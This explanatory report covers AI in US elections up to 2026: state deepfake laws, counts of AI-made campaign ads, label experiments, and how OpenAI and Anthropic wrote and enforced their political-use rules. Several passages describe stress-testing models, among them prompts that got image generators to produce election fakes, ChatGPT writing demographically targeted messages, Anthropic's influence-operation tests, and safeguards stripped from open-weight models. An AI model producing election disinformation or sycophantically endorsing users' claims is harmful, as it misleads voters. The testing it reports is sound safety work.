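Lia Merivaki, a political scientist who studies election administration, advised state and local governments to set their own rules because no federal law governs AI in elections, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026).

### State laws and the courts

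*AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, divides the state laws into three groups. Most require a label. Some states, including Texas and Maryland, prohibit realistic imitations intended to deceive voters. Others, such as Montana and Virginia, let people sue over the unauthorised use of their face or voice. Colorado and Washington State also require a label in the file's metadata, which software could read even if a viewer missed the on-screen text.

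State laws differ enough to make a national campaign difficult to plan. California requires political committees to use the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Minnesota bans unauthorised deepfakes of candidates made to injure them or influence an election, even if the deepfakes are labelled. Many states apply their laws only during a set period before the vote, typically 60 to 120 days. In most states the candidate shown in the deepfake can sue, but in Maryland only the state can enforce the law. Penalties range from small fines to prison.

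Courts have overturned deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because the laws did not properly exempt satire. The California law, AB 2839, banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content. Christopher Kohls sued after making a parody campaign ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. The law permitted parody only with a label in letters at least as large as any others on the screen. Judge John Mendez found that such a label would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. He blocked most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025.

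The same month, Mendez struck down AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and Mendez ruled that California could not override it. That decision matters more for platform rules because it limits a state's power to make a company's voluntary promise legally binding. The case did not cover California's separate labelling law for political committees.

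Private rules have an advantage over state laws because the First Amendment restrains governments but leaves companies free to set terms for the ads they sell. Google can therefore require a label on a parody when a state cannot, though it can also drop the requirement.

### The AI ads of 2026

The best count of AI-made political ads comes from the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a university research group that tracks American election advertising. In its first count, in May 2026, the group found 33 ads backed by $19.7 million in spending. Twenty had first appeared since the start of April.

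The researchers found ads by following news reports, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer, and using information from the tracking company AdImpact, which also estimated the spending. Their staff flagged other ads that looked synthetic, and the team then confirmed them. In September, the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) had 164 ads on its list and warned that this was still an undercount because many uses of AI are hard to see. For example, an AI-made handshake used in place of stock footage is harder to notice than a fake speech.

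| Count | Ads | Spending | Share of ads with an AI disclaimer | Share of ads from Republican sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% | 70% |
| September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% | 80% |
| To 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 27% | 81% |

The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) reported the October total. The ads had run in 34 states, and the group had detected less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the 2024 cycle, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. A more thorough search may explain some of the increase, but a rise of more than 2,700 times is far too large for it to explain most.

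Known AI-made ads accounted for no more than about 2% of spending on political ads in the 2026 campaign, by either of two estimates of total spending. AdImpact estimated in October that the total had passed $10 billion, as Dale Leal (2026) reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026) put its own total at more than $7 billion.

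The share of listed ads with a disclaimer fell as the list grew. Based on the percentages, 16 of the first 33 ads had one, as did about 35 of the 131 added by September and eight or nine of the next 56, added by mid-October (about 15%). Campaigns may have become less willing to disclose AI, but the search also changed. Coders can easily find ads with disclaimers, but they often find unlabelled ones only when they notice something odd. The coding had only just begun in May, so the first count probably exaggerated how often campaigns disclosed AI.

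In September, unlabelled ads made up 69% of the ads but 78% of the spending, an average of roughly $550,000 per ad, compared with $350,000 for labelled ads. Viewers were therefore probably even less likely to see a label than the count of ads suggests.

After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a higher total, $187 million, from the journalism organisation Poynter. That total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, which fits Wesleyan's figures. If it extends the same count, campaigns spent another $50 million in the 23 days between 11 October and the vote. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. No figure for disclaimers in those final weeks appears to be public.

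### What the count can and can't measure

The count combines online ads with ads on broadcast television and streaming, so the 73% figure doesn't show how often Google and Meta failed to enforce their rules on AI-made ads. Google's rule doesn't cover ads on local television stations, and federal law forbids broadcasters to censor a candidate's ads. A campaign could follow every platform's rule and still show an unlabelled ad to millions of television viewers.

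The count could also miss some labels that platforms displayed. Meta adds its notice around the video, so a researcher who watches only a copy of the video may not see the notice. Also, not every unlabelled ad broke a rule. The platforms' rules exempt obvious cartoons, and about 20 states had no law on the subject in June.

Other features of the count make disclosure look more common than it was. Searching for disclaimers finds labelled ads more easily than unlabelled ones, and the ads the researchers missed almost certainly had no visible label. The figures are strong evidence that voters usually saw AI-made ads without a disclaimer, but they reveal little about how well any particular company enforced its rules.

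No one appears to have broken down disclosure rates by platform or by state law. Researchers should be able to do this fairly easily for Meta, because its archive records which advertisers disclosed AI. They could find which ads on Wesleyan's list ran on Facebook or Instagram and check each entry. Comparing states would be harder, since states with a law may differ in other ways from those without one. Still, even a simple table of disclosure rates by state would be more useful for judging the laws than the national average.

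### Missing labels where the law requires them

State laws did not reliably produce labels either. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, an Associated Press story (Goldin, 2026), describes a 43-second ad for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York. In the ad, AI-made versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, talk while walking through a park, and the conversation makes both look bad. New York law requires political communications to disclose the use of AI. Small text throughout the ad names Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor, but nothing in it mentions AI.

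In August the state's Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections about Blakeman's use of AI in his ads. The complaint is an allegation, and the campaign did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. The case shows how a campaign can include one required disclosure and omit another in the same ad. A missing AI label is harder to notice than a missing sponsor's name, because viewers may not know that the scene is fake. Here, the people shown were famous and their party had an incentive to complain.

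Oregon passed its disclosure law in 2024, but the law was not tested until 2026, according to *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026). Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican running for Congress, posted unlabelled AI videos of Democratic politicians. One showed Governor Tina Kotek and Representative Janelle Bynum tormenting children in a Satanic ritual, and had more than 300,000 views on Facebook by July.

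A Democratic candidate in another district asked for an investigation on 15 May. Lockwood lost the primary that month, and in July the state was still investigating. The law covers depictions that "a reasonable person would believe" are real, and it exempts satire. Lockwood denies breaking the law and has a plausible defence, because Kotek's eyes glow red in the video and Bynum has claws. Any rule based on realism has a weakness, because a video can be too absurd to need a label and still damage the person it depicts.

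Oregon's fine of up to $10,000 could be a serious penalty for cheap social media posts like Lockwood's videos, but not for a large campaign. Spending on the average ad in Wesleyan's October count was about $620,000, so the maximum fine would have added less than 2% to the cost. A candidate would rationally ignore such a law if they expected the label to reduce the ad's value by more than the fine, especially since the penalty would probably come after the election.

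Platforms have a stronger penalty than states do. Meta can reject an ad before anyone sees it, while Oregon has to investigate and persuade a judge. This should make platform rules more effective than state laws against a campaign that cares only about the next two weeks. But a platform first has to recognise that the ad was made with AI, and it has little commercial reason to look hard. A state has to give reasons and accept an appeal, which takes longer but better protects a wrongly accused candidate.

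### Labels that arrive late or explain little

An ad with a label can still mislead viewers. In 2026 Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and Republican candidate for the Senate, ran an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico rewrites the Book of Genesis and announces that God is nonbinary. Dale Leal found that a notice appeared only at the 20-second mark, so anyone who stopped watching before then would not have seen it.

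The notice stated that "certain video content" was AI-generated, without specifying which parts. Dale Leal traced the words to Talarico's past remarks, while Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, described the monologue as fabricated. Two reporters described the same labelled ad so differently that an ordinary viewer can hardly be expected to separate the real quotations from the invented scene. A more useful label would state that Talarico never gave this speech and identify any words taken from elsewhere.

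Texas bans deepfakes intended to deceive voters, but that intent is hard to prove when an ad is labeled and its setting is implausible. Labels can therefore protect sponsors as well as viewers.

### Whether labels change what viewers believe

Experiments suggest that a label can make people doubt a fake image but often doesn't remove its influence. *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which a total of 7,579 Americans saw social media posts with misleading AI-made images. Some labels described how the image was made, and others warned that it might mislead. Every label tested reduced belief in the post's claim, but labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with the post.

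This supports labels for images offered as evidence. If Ruiz's opponent publishes a fake photograph of her taking a bribe, its effect depends on viewers believing that a camera recorded the scene, and a label directly counters that belief. It is less clear that "AI-generated" is the best wording, because the claim an image supports can be true or false whether the image was made with AI or a camera.

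Labels seem to do much less to weaken the effect of a written argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although most participants believed them. This is reasonable, since a good argument is no worse because software wrote it. An AI label on a campaign's persuasive text would therefore probably do little to reduce its effect.

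Deepfake videos can influence people who know the videos are fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed participants a video of a person apparently confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. Many of them still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who had believed the warning. The people in these videos were strangers, so the effect may be weaker for a politician about whom voters already have firm opinions than for a little-known candidate like Ruiz.

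Babwah Brennen and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates* that AI disclaimers lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate who ran the ad. In an attack ad, the label hurt the attacker without repairing the target's reputation. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* also points to growing evidence that ads made with AI may backfire.

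This penalty helps explain the low disclosure rates, because a campaign that ticks the box accepts it while a less honest rival avoids it. Voters' disapproval of deception makes the problem worse, since the more they dislike deceptive ads, the more a sponsor gains by hiding how it made one. Greenwood reported that in a survey by a political consultants' foundation, 95% of likely voters considered it unacceptable to create a video of an opponent saying something they never said.

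Patchy labelling may also make the unlabelled ads more convincing. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) attached warnings to some false news headlines and found that people then rated false headlines without warnings as more accurate. The experiment used only headlines, so the effect may not apply to AI videos. If it does, labelling 27% of AI-made ads could increase trust in some of the other 73%. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, warned Rogelberg of the opposite danger, that voters would stop believing anything.

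Participants in all these experiments were also more likely to notice labels than voters watching television or using a phone, where they may scroll past small text without reading it. The participants were usually paying attention, and the researchers controlled where the label appeared.

The midterms offer little evidence that AI-made ads decided elections. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Talarico, one of the most frequently deepfaked candidates, won the Texas Senate race. But Republican groups bought most of these ads in a year when their party lost races up and down the ballot, so the results don't isolate the ads' effect on voters. Without an experiment that varied the ads or their labels during the campaign, no one can say whether Talarico would have won by more if Paxton's ad had never run, or if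 its notice had appeared in the first second.

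## What AI developers' usage policies say about politics

An AI label appears only after a campaign has made its ad, but the model's developer can act earlier by refusing to help make it. OpenAI and Anthropic both began by restricting campaign use of their models. Since November 2026, they have disagreed about writing a different message for each group of voters, which OpenAI still forbids and Anthropic mostly allows.

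### A contract with several layers of enforcement

A usage policy is legally part of a contract. Anyone who uses Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, accepts Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which include the policy. Developers of open-weight models often put similar restrictions in the copyright licence that comes with the model. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) distinguishes such policies from model cards, which describe a model's intended uses but are not binding.

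The contract is only between the developer and its customer. If a campaign uses Claude to send voters a false polling date, the voters generally can't sue under a contract they never signed. Anthropic could sue, but its policy relies on the simpler penalty of restricting or closing the account.

Other layers of enforcement apply before that. Suppose Ruiz's aide asks Claude for a text message that gives the opponent's supporters the wrong polling day. Anthropic has trained the model to refuse such requests, and on its own website it adds standing instructions, called a system prompt, to every conversation. Separate software, called a classifier, looks for signs of a violation. If the aide seems to belong to a larger operation, a threat intelligence team can investigate, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

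Most of these layers vanish when a developer releases a model's weights, because the model then runs on somebody else's computer.

| Layer | Model the developer hosts | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or licence | Binding, and the developer knows the account | Binding, but the developer rarely knows who is using the model |
| Trained refusals | Present | Present until a user retrains the model to remove them |
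| System prompt | The developer controls it in its own app | The user controls it |
| Classifiers | Present | Absent, unless the user installs them |
| Account review | Present | Absent |
| Suspension | Possible | Impossible |

Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's study had released the weights of their main model. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, used Meta's Llama 2 licence. Meta could in theory enforce its terms against someone who used one of these models to write fake voting notices, but only if it found out about the misuse.

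Some AI developers sell their models through other companies. Amazon and Google, for example, sell access to Claude through their cloud services, and Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) mentioned working with both to detect election misuse there. Klyman found it unclear how far developers' contracts with such partners changed the usage rules.

### The 2024 survey

Klyman collected the policies of the 30 developers in April 2024, identified 127 distinct prohibited uses, and recorded which policies prohibited each one. Twenty-six policies prohibited disinformation, making it one of the most commonly prohibited uses, but only nine explicitly restricted political content.

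Among developers that kept their weights private, Anthropic had the most detailed policy, with 69 prohibited uses. OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, had 46 each, and a smaller company called Writer had 14. These counts measure detail better than strictness, because a single ban on all political advocacy counts as one prohibited use but prohibits more activity than ten narrow rules about fake endorsements and robocalls.

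Klyman also found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies, and that they alone decided what counted as acceptable. The law did little to change this. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give their policies to regulators and to companies that build on the models, but Klyman noted that it doesn't require them to enforce those policies. Chinese rules go further and require providers to warn, limit or cut off users who break the law.

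OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their policies since the survey, so it is now a historical record. Nobody seems to have repeated the count. The closest thing is Bernard's (2026) *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, which compares ten companies' election plans and is more current but much narrower.

### OpenAI's limits on mass campaigning

OpenAI's usage policy of March 2023 barred customers from producing campaign material in high volumes or tailoring it to particular demographic groups. By June 2026 the formal policy had broadened to prohibit "any use for" political campaigning, as Bernard pointed out, but the company's public statements suggested that campaigns could use its tools for many things.

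OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page, defines campaigning narrowly as creating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The restriction applies to every user, including a volunteer with a personal account.

Ruiz's aide may therefore use ChatGPT to summarise polls, plan events, analyse the budget or write a memo to staff. The aide may also use it to draft a speech for Ruiz to give or slogans for somebody to say aloud. But the aide may not use it to write campaign emails or texts, decide which voter should get which message, or build a chatbot that talks to voters. OpenAI forbids messages tailored to individuals or groups "even if a human reviews them before they are sent".

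This distinction can produce odd results. ChatGPT may help with a speech that two million people will watch on television, but apparently not with an email to 200 supporters. The likely reason is that a candidate can give only a limited number of speeches, while software can send a different email to every voter in the district. OpenAI describes the limits as a way to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". That is an argument for a temporary rule, but it doesn't explain how to tell when the rule should end.

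The definition also leaves out most issue campaigns. A charity that wants 50 letters in favour of a carbon tax isn't supporting a candidate and may not be supporting a ballot measure. OpenAI has a separate ban on lobbying, but while that would probably cover letters to legislators, it might not cover letters to the public.

A campaign that relies on the help page takes a small risk, because the formal policy is broader and OpenAI could presumably use it to close an account for something the help page appears to permit. OpenAI has little reason to do so now, but it could easily rewrite the help page.

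OpenAI began showing ads in some of its consumer products in 2026, and announced that it would not accept political ones "this cycle". OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) linked this decision to the rule on mass campaign messages. It would be inconsistent to forbid customers to write campaign ads with ChatGPT but sell them ad space beside its answers. An update on 20 October, two weeks before the midterms, confirmed the refusal.

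OpenAI still has to recognise political ads before it can reject them, as Meta and Google do in Europe. Its commitment to reject them covers only "this cycle", not 2028.

The October update also said that ChatGPT now uses a cartoon style when someone asks for an image that depicts election interference or might discourage voting, so that nobody mistakes an imagined scene for a photograph. This leaves room for satire, which the courts found California's deepfake law failed to do. A cartoon could still give the wrong polling day, although OpenAI's policy forbids that too.

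### Anthropic's five versions

Anthropic's policy has changed more. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists five versions since September 2023. The table omits the version of 26 June 2024, which came 20 days after another. In October 2024, Anthropic was still describing the same ban on campaigning.

| In force from | What the policy forbade in politics | When Anthropic could act |
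|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2023 | Campaigning and lobbying by businesses | "If we discover" a violation |
| 6 June 2024 | Campaigning and lobbying by anyone | "If we learn" of a violation |
| 15 September 2025 | Deception, disruption of elections, and personalised targeting of voters | "If we learn" of a violation |
| 12 November 2026 | Deception and disruption of elections | "If we suspect" a violation |

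Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred businesses from using Claude for "political campaigning or lobbying", including targeted campaigns to influence an election or referendum.

In spring 2024 Anthropic extended the ban to all users. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) told them not to promote "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* presented the revision as a clarification of what lobbying and campaigning meant, but the revision also greatly expanded the ban. Read literally, the new rule prohibited a student from asking Claude for an essay in favour of a carbon tax.

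Such requests are part of ordinary use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported that about 5.75% of American conversations in a one-week sample from its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Many of these people were only following the news or looking for government services, but a rule against promoting any position would affect some of the others. Anthropic is very unlikely to have enforced the rule literally. In October 2024 it said it suspended accounts only "in some extreme cases".

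On 15 September 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ban on political uses to those that were deceptive or disruptive, or that involved "voter and campaign targeting". Its *Usage policy update* (2025) said that a broad prohibition had seemed appropriate because nobody knew how AI-written content might affect democratic processes, and that the company still took those risks seriously. But users had complained that the ban also obstructed policy research, civic education and political writing.

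This version let the aide ask for an ordinary campaign leaflet. It still barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", in a section headed by an instruction not to "Engage in Targeted Campaign Activities". By April 2026, Anthropic's safety tests treated requests for campaign content as legitimate, meaning that the model should help with them.

### The version of November 2026

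Anthropic announced the next version on 8 October 2026, less than four weeks before the midterms. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) described most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules for a model that now did longer and more independent work. The company had seen state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. Its policy already forbade this, but the rules were scattered across several sections, so Anthropic gathered them into a new section on deceptive campaigns.

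The new section is more specific than the old rules. It forbids users from hiding who sponsored a message meant to influence public opinion, or spreading content through outlets that only appear to be independent. It also covers the newer trick of creating a network of websites that repeat the same claim so that search engines and chatbots will treat it as well supported.

The elections section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still prohibits false information about candidates and voting, impersonation of a campaign or official, attempts to suppress turnout, and mass automated messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin. It no longer prohibits personalised targeting, and its heading no longer mentions targeted campaigning. Every earlier version had forbidden targeted campaigns in some form.

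Reporters described the change in opposite ways. In the Engadget story *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, Shanklin (2026) reported that the company was tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms. Rijo emphasised that campaigns no longer faced a blanket ban on personalised targeting. Rijo's description is better on the main point. By Anthropic's account, the deception rules mostly restated existing prohibitions, while removing the targeting rule lifted a real restriction. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November, nine days after the midterms, so the old limits on targeting covered the whole campaign.

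Other rules could still restrict the use of voter data. The policy forbids tracking people's online activities or associations without their consent, so a campaign that fed Claude a record of each voter's social media posts might violate that rule. The rule on building profiles of individuals applies only to profiles that serve some other prohibited use, and ordinary campaign targeting is no longer prohibited.

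The new version also lets Anthropic act when it suspects a violation, whereas previously it had to learn of one. This makes sense for a network of fake accounts, which can achieve its purpose in the days an investigator needs to prove who runs it. It also makes mistakes more likely, and an honest campaign that lost its account in late October could be without it for the rest of the race. The policy partly offsets this risk by including warnings among the possible responses, as the 2023 version also did.

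Since 2024, the policy has also allowed Anthropic to agree on different restrictions with government customers, so the public text does not describe the rules for every customer.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have written much less about campaigns. Google's elections page, as Bernard described it in June 2026, covered watermarks and the company's rules for search and ads but listed no specific safeguards against deceptive political content from Gemini, its main model. Google's ad business, by contrast, has restricted the targeting of election ads since 2019.

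Meta's election statement covered AI labels on ads and deceptive campaigns on its platforms, but not safeguards for its chatbot or for Llama, its family of open-weight models. Llama's policy does prohibit creating or promoting disinformation. Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and cited a San Francisco Standard report that xAI's model would readily endorse candidates.

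Smaller companies' policies also vary. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, prohibits use for political campaigns. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, and the French developer Mistral both have election rules.

### Fifty letters to fifty groups

The differences are easier to see with an example. Suppose Ruiz's aide sorts the public voter file for 40,000 people in the district into 50 groups by age, neighbourhood and party registration, then asks a model to write each group a letter about school funding. The letter to retired Republicans discusses property values, while the one to young Democrats discusses class sizes. Every letter is truthful and names the campaign as its sender.

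| Policy | One letter for everybody | 50 versions for 50 groups |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 | Not clearly forbidden | Forbidden |
| OpenAI, 2026 guidance | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Forbidden to businesses | Forbidden to businesses |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Allowed | Probably allowed |

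The policies leave several of these answers uncertain. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic would have had to decide whether a campaign committee counted as a business, and whether a volunteer working from home did. Under the 2025 rule, which referred to "individual profiles or data", the aide might argue that a letter to a group isn't aimed at an individual. That argument would probably fail, because the aide used each person's record to form the groups and Anthropic had said it meant to prohibit voter targeting.

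The hardest part of the 2026 version is the rule on automated messages that conceal their artificial origin. If the aide prints the letters with Ruiz's signature and never mentions AI, it is unclear whether that silence counts as concealment. People have long accepted that staff write a politician's letters. A stricter reading would require a notice on every letter.

The letters could cause a problem even if they are all true. Ruiz could stress low taxes to one group and higher spending to another, and no voter would see both. If these were Facebook ads, a reporter could compare them in the ad archive, but the platforms' archives leave out letters and emails, so the contradiction would be harder to notice. A ban by the AI developer could at least keep its own model from writing the letters.

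That ban is easy to avoid, however. A campaign that OpenAI turns away can take the same request to Claude and will probably get letters that are just as good, whereas one that Meta turns away has no other seller through which to reach the same Facebook users. The campaign could also run Llama on its own computer, where no developer would see the request. OpenAI's rule therefore makes tailored letters only slightly harder to produce unless other developers adopt it too. It does more to keep OpenAI's own products from being used to write them.

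### Who changed the rules, and on what evidence

Each company made these changes on its own. Anthropic gave 31 days' notice in 2025 and 35 in 2026, which is enough time for customers to adjust but leaves little time for anyone to object. It has said it works with outside policymakers, experts and civil society groups when it evaluates its policies. The feedback it cited for the 2025 change came from users, some of whom wanted to produce political writing. Most of the voters who would receive that writing are not customers and had no comparable way to give feedback.

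The speed is still an advantage. Anthropic took 15 months to correct a ban that was plainly too broad, whereas the FEC took eleven years to adopt its rule on internet disclaimers. The company also seems to have learned from experience in writing its deception rules, because it described a kind of misuse it had observed and then wrote a more precise rule against it. Since 2024, the overall direction has consistently been away from banning political persuasion and towards banning deceit.

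Anthropic's decision to drop its bar on targeting is harder to defend as a lesson from experience. In August 2025 the company kept the bar as one of the safeguards that made the looser policy acceptable, and said that the policy would prohibit activity that was "misleading or invasive". It removed that safeguard less than 14 months after it took effect. A reasonable argument for the removal is that parties have tailored their mail to different groups for decades and the law allows this. The 2020 Facebook experiment also found no reliable effect from removing ads targeted with uploaded lists and similar tools, but it didn't test what happens when software can write a separate appeal for everyone in a district.

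OpenAI has been more consistent on this question. Its formal text is now broader and its guidance more detailed, but it would have forbidden the 50 letters in 2023 and would still forbid them now. That consistency doesn't make its rule better, because the practice it has forbidden for longer may be harmless. Neither company's policy establishes whether tailored letters harm voters.

Anthropic keeps earlier versions of its policy online with their dates, so its changes are fairly easy to check. Comparing the versions shows that the targeting rule is gone, although the company described most of the revision as clarification.

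## How well AI developers have enforced their rules

By late 2026 the leading chatbots usually refused to endorse familiar lies about elections, but image generators still made convincing fakes on request. The evidence comes from developers' own tests, outsiders' tests, and reports about the accounts that developers caught, none of which shows how much misuse the developers missed.

### The first tests

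OpenAI announced a rule against tailoring campaign material to particular groups before it could enforce it. In August 2023, when the rule was five months old, The Washington Post asked ChatGPT for a message urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump, and for another urging a city dweller in their twenties to vote for Joe Biden. ChatGPT wrote both. OpenAI said it was still looking for a safeguard that wouldn't also block legitimate requests, such as marketing copy for a small business. This is difficult because a message selling shoes to women in their forties looks much like one promoting a candidate to them.

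OpenAI's first known action against a campaign came in January 2024. A group supporting Dean Phillips, a congressman who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination, had hired a start-up called Delphi to build Dean.Bot, which talked to voters in an imitation of Phillips's voice and told them it was an AI. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account days before the New Hampshire primary, after The Washington Post reported the group's plans. This violation was especially easy to catch because the sponsors wanted people to find the bot. Reporters would not have noticed a campaign that quietly used ChatGPT to write its emails.

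Image generators did badly in the first large test. *Fake Image Factories*, a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested 40 prompts about the 2024 US election on each of four tools: Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and DreamStudio. The tools produced what the report classed as election disinformation, such as a fake photograph of ballots in a dumpster, in 41% of the 160 attempts. Midjourney's rate was 65%, which implies a rate of about one in three for the other tools combined.

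Three of the four tools had specific policies against election disinformation, so the result is good evidence of weak enforcement. However, the exact percentage depends on what counts as disinformation. One prompt asked for an image of Trump sitting sadly in a jail cell, which could be satire or a hoax depending on the caption. An image generator receives only the prompt, so its developer has to either refuse some requests for satire or allow some hoaxes.

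### The pledge signed in Munich

On 16 February 2024, at a security conference in Munich, 20 companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections. The group later grew to 27 and included platforms such as Meta and TikTok and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Midjourney was not among the original signers. The companies made eight commitments, including assessing their models for election risks, detecting deceptive content, and telling the public what they were doing about it.

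The accord was not binding. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* suggested that its vague wording had probably helped attract so many different companies. Three months later, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers had not seen enough concrete action.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, assessed the results a year after the signing in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It drew on three chances for companies to report their progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, the accord's website, and a request from the center. About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but only 12 of the 27 answered the center. On average, the companies' reports addressed 66% of the eight commitments. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok were among six companies that responded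 all three times.

The reports were often vague. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, without describing anything they had done. Adobe's list of steps in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* began with its role in founding two groups that work on provenance signals, both years older than the accord.

These ratings are a better measure of what companies reported than of what they did. For *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center assumed that every company was telling the truth, so it may have credited some with work they did badly or not at all. It also counted silence as failure. Nearly two thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had submitted no report, and some of them may have kept their promises without saying so. The accord's main weakness was that it gave outsiders no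 way to check what companies had done.

In *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, Frazier (2025) partly credited AI developers and public policies for a calmer 2024 than many had feared. The Brennan Center agreed that there was no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election. But a calm year is weak evidence that the pledge worked, since propagandists may have found AI less useful than expected.

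The accord seems to have lapsed since. Lawrence Norden, who runs the Brennan Center's elections programme, told Hendrix in August 2026 that the accord's website had apparently disappeared and that there had been no recent reporting on the commitments (*How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, 2026). Bernard reported that Warner had written to the companies again that March to recommend new measures.

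### Anthropic's tests of its own models

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures of any AI developer. In April 2026, it released test results for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company wrote 300 harmful requests about elections, such as asking for misinformation, and paired them with 300 legitimate ones, such as asking for campaign material, so a model that refused everything would score only 50%. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts, and Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8%).

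If a model makes no mistakes on 300 harmful requests, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. A larger uncertainty is whether real requests resemble the test prompts. Anthropic based the prompts on how people talk to Claude about elections, but it chose them itself and decided which answers were appropriate.

Both models did worse in a harder test, which simulated long conversations with someone running an influence operation, a coordinated attempt to manipulate opinion by means such as fake personas. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 46% chance of at least one success with Opus 4.7 and about 65% with Sonnet 4.6. The test didn't include Anthropic's monitoring software, which has more chances to detect someone who tries repeatedly.

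Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence operation by themselves. With their safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, Opus 4.7 and a more powerful model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic judged that the models would still need substantial human direction. The comparison is useful evidence of what the safeguards accomplish because it tests the same models with and without them. Outsiders usually can't do this because they can test only the version the company sells.

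A developer's own tests therefore have advantages. But the developer also decides whether to publish the results, and it has a reason to withhold embarrassing ones. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the 90% figure as well as the 100%.

### Chatbots and false claims

The Brennan Center ran the broadest outside test between February and August 2026. Its researchers posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories and gave six chatbots false claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and noncitizen voting. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that all six rejected the claims, even when pressed. Norden told Hendrix this was surprising because chatbots tend to agree with whoever is asking.

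The details were much less reliable. Half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three had a factual error. For example, Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. A slip like this does little harm in a sound rebuttal, but the same error rate would be far more serious in answers about where and when to vote.

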